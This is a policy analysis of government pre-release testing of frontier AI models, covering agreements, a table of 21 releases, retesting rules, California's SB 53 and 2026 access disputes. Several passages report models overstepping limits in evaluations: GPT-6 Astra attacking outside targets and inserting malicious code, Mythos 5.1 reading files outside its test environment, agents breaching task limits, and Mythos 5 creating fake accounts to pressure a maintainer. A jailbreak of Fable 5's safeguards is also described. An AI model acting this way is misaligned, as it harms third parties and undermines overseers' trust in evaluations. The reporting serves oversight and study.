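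Smaller and open-source laboratories also worry about losing business. If customers come to regard reviewed models as "government-approved", they may avoid a company that cannot get a review, even if its model is just as safe. Large buyers such as banks and hospitals seem especially likely to think this way, since federal approval would make a purchase easier to defend. Nolan noted, however, that exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obligations. A start-up that depends on a single launch might well prefer to avoid a month of government access.

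Starting with the few largest firms makes practical sense because they train most of the models at the frontier and the American centre is small. Its 40-odd evaluations, which include tests of models already on sale, amount to at most about two a month after the first agreements, while one company can release several updates in a quarter. If the centre spread its staff across every American laboratory, it would have less time for the models most likely to be dangerous, and a rushed test can be worse than none if people trust the result.

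This argument supports choosing models by capability, but the membership was decided by which large companies agreed to join. Company size is also a poor guide to who will build the next frontier model. xAI was founded in 2023 and took about two years to reach the top of an independent ranking. A modest improvement would be for the centre to publish a contact and a rule, such as a score on a standard test, for when it wants to see a small developer's model. It could then ignore most small developers most of the time without missing one that suddenly became important.

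### Britain's separate access

AISI could get models early without the American agreements. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024, two months before the company signed with the American institute. AISI then shared its results with its American counterpart.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had yet to let Britain's AISI test their models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. More than two years later, Meta was still "working through the details" of an agreement with that institute's successor.

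Britain later signed broad memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These were statements of cooperation on research, security and public services. AISI had tested models from each company before that company signed, so the signing dates don't show when testing began. xAI and Meta had no comparable public memorandum by the end of 2025, and AISI had published no pre-release test of a model from either.

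### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A good relationship with AISI did not guarantee early access to any particular model. London-based Google DeepMind had accepted the Bletchley statement on government testing. In Seoul, Google also promised to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it beat rival systems on common benchmarks by wide margins.

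Google published a model card, its version of a system card, 22 days after the release, with only a short passage on safety tests. A fuller document, published on 28 April, mentioned external testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether AISI was among them.

In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one when the model was ready for general use. But Google had offered the model to all users of its free app a few days earlier. Since a company can call a model experimental even after releasing it to the public, the label doesn't show whether testing should have finished.

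In an open letter on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They alleged that it had released the model without details of its safety testing and had not said whether government bodies had taken part. They asked the company to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and the signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

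Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI. It also told Time magazine that it had given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. It has not given the exact date of that access.

Google has a reasonable defence of the timing of AISI's access. As an American company, it could keep its Seoul promises without giving AISI any access, and the Bletchley statement did not require a test before every release. Still, many people who heard the Bletchley announcement would have expected AISI to get earlier access.

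The complaint about openness is stronger, because Google had promised to explain the role of outside evaluators, yet it took five months and a public letter to establish when AISI got the model. The statement that AISI had checked Gemini 2.5 was true, but a reader would naturally have assumed the check came before the launch.

By contrast, when Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3, in November 2025, it said it had given AISI early access. The letter may have contributed, or AISI may have obtained access through its ordinary dealings with Google. Google still had no agreement with the American centre and did not announce one for almost another six months.

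## What release documents say about new models and incremental updates

Signing dates show when a tester could start asking a company for its models. To find out whether anyone tested a particular model, readers can check the documents released with it: a system card, a shorter model card, a launch announcement or, occasionally, a report by the tester. In a sample of 21 releases from 2025 and 2026, government testers tested every new generation of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with American agreements since 2024, but only five of their nine updates.

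### Twenty-one releases

The sample covers only some releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, and its latest entry dates from September 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of developers' safety documents, has 22 cards from five of these companies but also leaves out many releases. The sample's counts can therefore show a pattern but not a reliable rate.

Each release has one of four codes:

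- Tested: the developer or the tester names a government body that tested the model before release.
- Access: the developer describes early government access but no test.
- Not tested: the developer acknowledges that the government tester got the model only after release.
- Silent: the launch documents mention no government test.

A release counts as an update here if it has a decimal version number, adds tools to an existing model, or is a cheaper version of a model already on sale. This rule is crude, since it makes Gemini 2.5 Pro an update even though Google presented it as its most intelligent model yet.

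| Release | Date | Type | Code | Government tester and role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 Feb 2025 | New generation | Silent | None named |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 Feb 2025 | Update | Tested | US institute and AISI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 Mar 2025 | Update | Not tested | AISI had access only after release |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 Apr 2025 | New generation | Silent | None named |
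| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 Apr 2025 | Update | Silent | No system card |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | New generation | Tested | US institute and AISI |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 Jul 2025 | New generation | Silent | No card at launch |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 Jul 2025 | Update | Tested | AISI, on safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 Aug 2025 | Update | Silent | None named |
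| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | New generation | Tested | CAISI and AISI |
| MAI-1-preview (Microsoft) | 28 Aug 2025 | New generation | Silent | None named |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 Sep 2025 | Update | Tested | CAISI and AISI |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 12 Nov 2025 | Update | Silent | None named |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | New generation | Access | AISI had early access |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 Nov 2025 | Update | Tested | AISI, on a pre-release snapshot |
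| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Feb 2026 | Update | Tested | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Apr 2026 | New generation | Tested | AISI, in its own report |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 Jul 2026 | Update | Silent | None in the report's contents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | 21 Jul 2026 | Update | Access | US government, no agency named |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 Sep 2026 | New generation | Tested | AISI, on alignment |
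| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 Sep 2026 | Update | Silent | None named |

The totals for new generations and updates look much alike:

| Code | New generations | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 4 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 1 |
| Not tested | 0 | 1 |
| Silent | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 12 |

That similarity is misleading because several of the new generations came from companies that had no agreement with the American centre. xAI, Meta and Microsoft account for five of the releases, and the documents for those five don't mention government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI together released four new generations, all of which were tested, and nine updates, five of which were tested.

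Most of the updates that testers saw were important. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were among the best models when they came out, and ChatGPT agent could operate a computer by itself. By contrast, GPT-5.1 was a modest revision, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna were cheaper than a stronger model that OpenAI already sold. The two companies may well have made sensible choices about which updates to submit for testing, though that explanation fits GPT-4.1 less well.

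No release document in the sample states that its model went without government testing. The one "not tested" entry comes from what Google told Time magazine five months after the launch.

### What the codes leave out

A government test may cover only one danger. The table of contents in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the CAISI exercise under biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an AISI test of the model's alignment, meaning whether it stays within what its users and developers intend.

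AISI built a new evaluation for Astra to test whether it would attack outsiders to win hard cybersecurity exercises. The exercises ran in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. The evaluation did not measure how much Astra could help with a biological weapon.

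Early access to a model also doesn't mean that the government tested it before release. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got ChatGPT agent before its launch and used the time to learn how it was built, then attacked the released version. The table lists ChatGPT agent as tested because AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse before the launch. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the US government before release. What officials did with it is unknown.

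Some documents mention outside testers without identifying them. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "partner" that saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files outside it. The partner could have been a government agency, a company or a nonprofit.

The word "release" is also ambiguous when a model comes out in stages. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI said it would continue testing with partners during the preview. A government test between those dates would have come after the first outside users had the model but before the public did.

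This section doesn't count private testers, though developers use them heavily. Four private organisations tried to break Astra's safeguards, and the evaluation company Apollo Research had access to the model for three days. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish freely. Government testers don't rely on developers for income, though they still need developers to give them access.

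### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers, with no system card. OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card.

The update from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 was large by OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. It could also take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for a sizeable codebase, up from 128,000.

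Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing was done. OpenAI was not required to publish one, but it had told governments that the cards were an important part of its accountability. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more necessary.

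When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, added to the company's defence. He said GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. That is a decent argument, because a careful test of a stronger model also indicates what a weaker one can do. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1. At launch, GPT-4.1 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than any model OpenAI had on sale, including o1, which scored 41%. o1 was the model that AISI and its American counterpart had examined before its release, so on coding, at least, their test could not set an upper limit on GPT-4.1's ability.

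GPT-4.1 matters here because OpenAI decided it was not a frontier model and so did not publish a system card, where readers would have looked for a government test. Coding skill isn't the same as hacking skill, and there is no sign that the model caused a disaster.

### How an update can add capability

The most familiar way to make an existing model more capable is further training, such as training it on more code or rewarding it for solving harder problems. The gains can be large even when the version number changes little. In its card for GPT-5.6, a point release after GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the model and its smaller variants "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability".

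A developer can also change the software around a model without changing the trained model itself. AI agents run inside a harness, software that passes the model its instructions, carries out its commands and manages its memory. Willison compared two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with OpenAI's own harness, which preserved the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. A tester who used only the standard harness would have underestimated what the same model could do after a software update.

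Removing restrictions can matter even more. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak Blue, in which approved security workers get a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. Astra's scores show the difference:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working demonstration of a software flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks on a system, to test its defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

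The model already had the skill, but a test of the public version's refusals would no longer apply once a user had the less restricted version. OpenAI kept some limits. Even in Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of more arbitrary cyber tasks. Anthropic similarly released one model under two names, Fable 5 with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 without some of them.

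Longer reasoning is easier to overlook because a developer can offer it as a setting. On the ExploitGym hacking test, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used about the same number of tokens. With far more tokens, the older model reached 30.3%, above the newer one's best of 22.1%. Which model is more capable therefore depends on how many tokens each can use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses extra computing power on each answer, it provided a system card for the ordinary GPT-5.4 Thinking model but not for the Pro version.

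A larger context lets a model work with more of a task at once. It might search an entire program for a flaw, or follow a long laboratory protocol without losing track of an earlier step. Tests made of short questions will barely detect the change.

New tools and longer working periods can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own computer and browser. OpenAI tested whether they kept to the limits of each task when doing several in a row. It flagged moderate breaches in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. It found no severe breaches. AISI's pre-release test covered the underlying Astra model, but running as a persistent agent with a browser gives the model many more opportunities to go wrong.

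An update can make a model worse at some tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering but got worse at retrieving several facts from a long text, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. A single overall score would not show either change, which is a reason to base any retesting rule on the specific skills that concern testers.

### When developers test again

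Most large developers have published a safety framework that explains when they assess a model for severe risks and how they respond to the results. Early versions often set numerical triggers for a new assessment. Several relied on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| Developer and version | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every doubling of effective compute |
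| OpenAI, April 2025 | Updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", or changes that make earlier findings no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
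| Anthropic, February 2026 | A model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than those in its last risk report |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | At least every six months for models within the framework |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all moved from numbers towards judgement. This has some merit, because effective compute is hard to measure and a new harness can raise a score without extra training, as Astra's did by 37 points. But an outsider can check a number more easily than a company's opinion that an increase was not "material". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly complained that the frameworks' danger thresholds are rarely quantitative.

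OpenAI's example, which uses the word "unexpectedly", could also be read to exclude planned improvements. If engineers set out to make an update much better at finding software flaws and succeed, the increase is significant but not unexpected. OpenAI would probably still assess such a model under the framework's broader test of whether an update might reach a new danger threshold.

Other developers are less specific. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and that Meta did not disclose its thresholds.

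Anthropic's old rule did not require a full assessment of Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. The company found that the model met neither of the rule's numerical conditions, because it was less than a fourfold advance on Opus 4 and only about ten weeks had passed. Anthropic ran many of the tests voluntarily. The model's card named no government tester.

OpenAI took a different shortcut with GPT-6 Luna. The company rates biological danger at two levels, High and Critical. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High, so OpenAI did not run the separate tests for Critical.

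These rules all govern when a company assesses its own model, and none requires it to go back to AISI or the American centre. A developer could follow its framework exactly and test every update without ever giving one to a government.

### Substantial modification in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

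The law does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets its own threshold. It must explain in its public framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives the developer's promise more force than anything in the federal agreements.

SB 53 might have changed the outcome for GPT-4.1. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company's statement that its model is "not a frontier model" would not determine whether the law covers it. OpenAI has not published the computing power used to train GPT-4.1, so we can't be sure whether it meets the definition. Even a full report under the law could have no government test to describe, since SB 53 does not require one.

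### Whether an update can inherit an earlier test

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in about a week in the first days of September 2026. Government testers cannot examine everything at that pace, so some updates have to rely on an earlier test.

Developers already reason this way about their own tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI kept the safeguards from the original card when it revised GPT-5.6 in August 2026. That autumn, it documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the Astra card, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

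The argument for relying on earlier tests is strongest when those tests covered a more capable model. If AISI found that a stronger model could not complete an attack, a weaker one with the same tools probably can't either. The argument is much weaker when the tested model is the update's predecessor, because the update is usually more capable and the earlier test gives only a lower limit on what it can do.

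Testing a stronger model may not be enough to assess the risks of a weaker one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. The blogger TheZvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, agreed that it was modestly below Fable 5 in general, but judged it much closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on dangerous tasks. He also reported that the filters on Opus 5 could trigger 85% less often than those on Fable 5. A somewhat weaker model with far fewer interruptions might be more useful to an attacker, and testing Fable 5 with its filters on would not show whether Opus 5 is.

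A less capable model does not necessarily behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". It also rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. An earlier capability test of a stronger model would not have revealed that change.

The main objection to inheritance is that many small steps add up. Suppose a government tester examines the imaginary Heron 1 and finds that it solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The company sends an update back for testing only if the score has risen by at least six points. It then releases five updates, each four points better than the last. Whether anyone tests them depends on what the company compares them with:

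| Version | Tasks solved | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 20 | Tested | Tested |
| Heron 1.1 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Heron 1.2 | 28 | 4 | 8, so the tester gets it |
| Heron 1.3 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Heron 1.4 | 36 | 4 | 8, so the tester gets it |
| Heron 1.5 | 40 | 4 | 4 |

If the company compares each version with the one before, no update qualifies for testing, and by Heron 1.5 users have a model that solves twice as many tasks as the one the government tested. If it instead compares each version with the last one tested, the government tests two of the five updates, and no untested release is more than four points ahead of a tested one.

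Measurement error makes the first rule worse. With 100 tasks, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about six points from chance alone, so the company could honestly report at every step that it had found no clear improvement. Comparing Heron 1.5 directly with Heron 1 would almost certainly reveal the total rise of 20 points, which is more than three times the standard error.

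Anthropic's old framework used the better baseline, the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment when effective compute reached four times that model's level. Five updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.3 would have reached 3.7 times the baseline, and a sixth would have reached 4.8 times and triggered an assessment. A slower series would have triggered one under the six-month clause.

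Real version histories resemble Heron's. Free Systems' index lists six point releases between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, often only a month or two apart. Government testers evaluated some of these models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulations of a whole attack. But a published evaluation doesn't by itself show that the test came before the launch, and no public rule ensured a test every few releases.

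A government test of one model can reasonably count for an update if the update scores lower on the relevant dangers and has the same tools and safeguards. GPT-6 Luna may come close to meeting these conditions, although OpenAI relied on its own tests for the comparison. If an update exceeds every tested model on a dangerous skill, no earlier government test can count for it.

### What silence can mean

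If a system card doesn't mention government testing, the model may not have been tested, or the test may have been confidential, which became more likely once the NSA had its own testing track. The company may also have left out an unflattering result.

Readers could once settle some of these cases by checking the American centre's own reports, but the centre no longer publishes them. By August 2026 Congress was asking why. By November officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

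Suppose governments test half of all updates, and four in five tests leave some public trace. Out of 100 updates, 50 are untested and another 10 are tested without leaving a trace. An update with no trace of testing then has a 10 in 60 chance of having been tested, or about 17%. If only two in five tests leave a trace, 30 of the 80 updates without one were tested, and the chance rises to about 38%. These figures are invented, but when testers publish less, a model card that doesn't mention testing is weaker evidence that the update went untested.

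The seven 2025 releases whose documents don't mention government testing are therefore better evidence of a missing test than the two from 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna pair. Meta had no agreement, so a confidential American test of Muse Spark is less likely. A confidential test of Sol or Luna is more plausible because OpenAI had agreements in both countries.

Two things partly offset the loss. Some American work still comes out through AISI, which released a joint assessment with CAISI in the summer of 2026 of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. SB 53 should also make it more informative when the largest developers don't mention outside evaluators, because they must now describe the part those evaluators played. The law allows them to redact details for national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason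 for secrecy permits.

Developers could remove most of the remaining doubt by adding one line to each system card stating which government bodies received the model, when, and whether they finished testing before release. The line could omit the results of classified tests. If no government body received the model, as may have been the case for Sol and Luna, the line could read "none".

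## Releases in 2026 that were blocked, delayed or withheld from a tester

Release documents rarely describe a company's dealings with a government before a launch, but company statements and press reports partly describe them for a few 2026 models. In June the US government forced an Anthropic model off the market even though American and British testers had already examined it. Later that month it had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved companies. By September it had asked both developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American testers had finished examining them.

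The companies have said little about when they finished training these models, so most of the dates below begin with government access or release.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5, without the cyber filters, to a small group of security partners in its Project Glasswing.

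The release counts as tested because both governments had worked on the model before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic said at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a "brief initial testing window". In its statements, Anthropic describes tests of the safeguards but does not say whether either government also measured what the model could do without them.

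On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Read literally, the directive also barred AISI's staff, unless officials exempted them.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model the company tried could write the exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon technique gave access only to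 routine defensive work, which the company's filters blocked as a precaution.

That is Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. If Anthropic is right, the government testers may not have missed anything, because they could have seen the same behaviour before launch and thought it harmless. The company and the government disagreed about how serious a bypass must be to justify taking a model off the market, and they had no agreed scale for measuring severity.

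Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. A government that adopted a similar scale could tell developers before a launch which findings would make it intervene.

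The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

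### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while its rival's models were offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to release the model first to government-approved partners. The report, which relied on one unnamed source, described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

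The next day, OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). General release followed on 9 July, 13 days later.

It is unclear how much testing the government did before the preview. OpenAI said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government, which could mean it gave officials a working model or briefed them. The company told Axios that officials supported a wider launch as long as an "additional testing period" raised no concerns, so some testing was still to come when the first companies got the model. Under the June executive order, the government would get access before the partner stage, but officials had not yet written the framework for doing this.

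OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026), whereas Anthropic had been under a legal order. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its main product overnight. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was now choosing which companies got early access to both developers' models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

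AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, by early August. In its incident report of 4 August, AISI counted two unsanctioned actions by the model during cyber tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This doesn't show whether AISI had the model before 9 July.

Google announced on 21 July that the US government had had early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Forlini reported no objection or delay. Officials may hope a normal launch will look like this, but outsiders know less about it than about the disputes. For example, they don't know how long the government had the model.

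### Mythos 5.1 and the request about AISI

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI did not receive the model before the release. AISI was still receiving models from OpenAI, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before the launch on 3 September.

The Cabinet Office responded only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

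Most of the coverage was about Mythos 5.1, which few people could use. Anthropic's system card states that Fable 5.1, which was on general sale from the first day, has identical weights. The public was therefore using a filtered version of a model that AISI had not received in its less restricted form.

AISI had examined the previous model, Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.1 was better at hacking. In an Anthropic test of models' ability to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. AISI's results for Mythos 5 could therefore give only a lower limit on what the new model could do.

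METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release, and three private firms attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. The card's sections on this outside work don't mention any government body. Lack of time doesn't explain the omission, because Anthropic must have had a testable version of Mythos 5.1 by 18 August at the latest to give METR that access.

American officials probably did test Mythos 5.1. In June, Anthropic had promised "designated government partners" in the United States early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and Mythos 5.1 seems to fit that description. Jones wrote that the model went only to "US vetting organisations". But Anthropic described the recipients in its announcement as "a set of US organisations", which could mean approved customers.

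On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. This request likely explains the omission. As Stan recounts, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

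It is not clear when the office made the request. If it was already in force at the beginning of September, American testers may have finished with Astra before AISI received it. If it came later, Anthropic may have had its own reasons for holding back Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days before Politico's story. Citing the press reports, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to the companies' new models. Neither company had answered his request for confirmation. The reports make it likely, but not certain, that AISI did not receive these three models before launch. AISI's staff could presumably use the public versions after launch, but they would still have needed the companies' help to get versions with reduced safeguards.

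On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even if the report is right, the companies are allowed but not required to share their models.

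### One model and several governments

The European Commission had encountered the same US control over access in the spring. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model the company had released to selected partners in April. People familiar with the talks told CNBC that Anthropic had said it needed US permission, and that the US government opposed sharing the model widely with foreign governments. PPC Land, a trade news site that relayed CNBC's account, noted that the terms were still not fully clear.

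AISI had tested that model before its April release, but the Commission was still negotiating access almost two months later. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. An agreement on access doesn't mean the Commission tested anything. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said only that it wanted a clearer idea of the potential risks.

The table shows what the public evidence supports for the United States and Britain. "Unknown" means that no company statement or press report discussed here settles the point.

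| Model | Release in 2026 | US government before release | AISI before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, partners only | Had access, timing unclear | Tested |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested safeguards | Tested safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to partners, 9 July to the public | Saw a preview; extent of testing unclear | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Had access | Unknown |
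| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, approved users only | Probably tested | Did not receive it |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Unknown | Tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unknown | Reportedly withheld |

A model can therefore count as tested in one country but not in another. Mythos 5.1 was probably tested by the US government but not by the British government. To learn what it could do, British ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic, METR or whatever the US government chose to share.

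### Why these launches are a poor guide to ordinary ones

A testing rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because most of these models became news when a government stepped in or a tester was left out. Updates that companies quietly send to the American centre, or quietly withhold from it, usually go unreported.

The models are also unusual because they come from three of the best-known developers and most of them had hacking skills that worried officials. Governments had stronger reasons to examine Mythos 5.1 than to examine a cheaper model or a small revision, so ordinary updates probably get less attention than these models did. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are the closest to ordinary releases in the table, and they are among the models with the least evidence.

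Anthropic's memorandum with AISI did not secure access to Mythos 5.1, and the Fable 5 case shows that governments can intervene even after government testers have examined a model.

### American tests first, or both at once

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared new models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

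The sensible argument behind this is that a model able to find unknown flaws in widely used software gives everyone who has it a head start over the people who must fix that software. Each additional tester also adds staff and computers that could leak the findings. AISI had given Washington a concrete reason to worry in July, although the official's quoted remarks don't mention it. During one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) called this a serious incident, though it caused no real-world harm.

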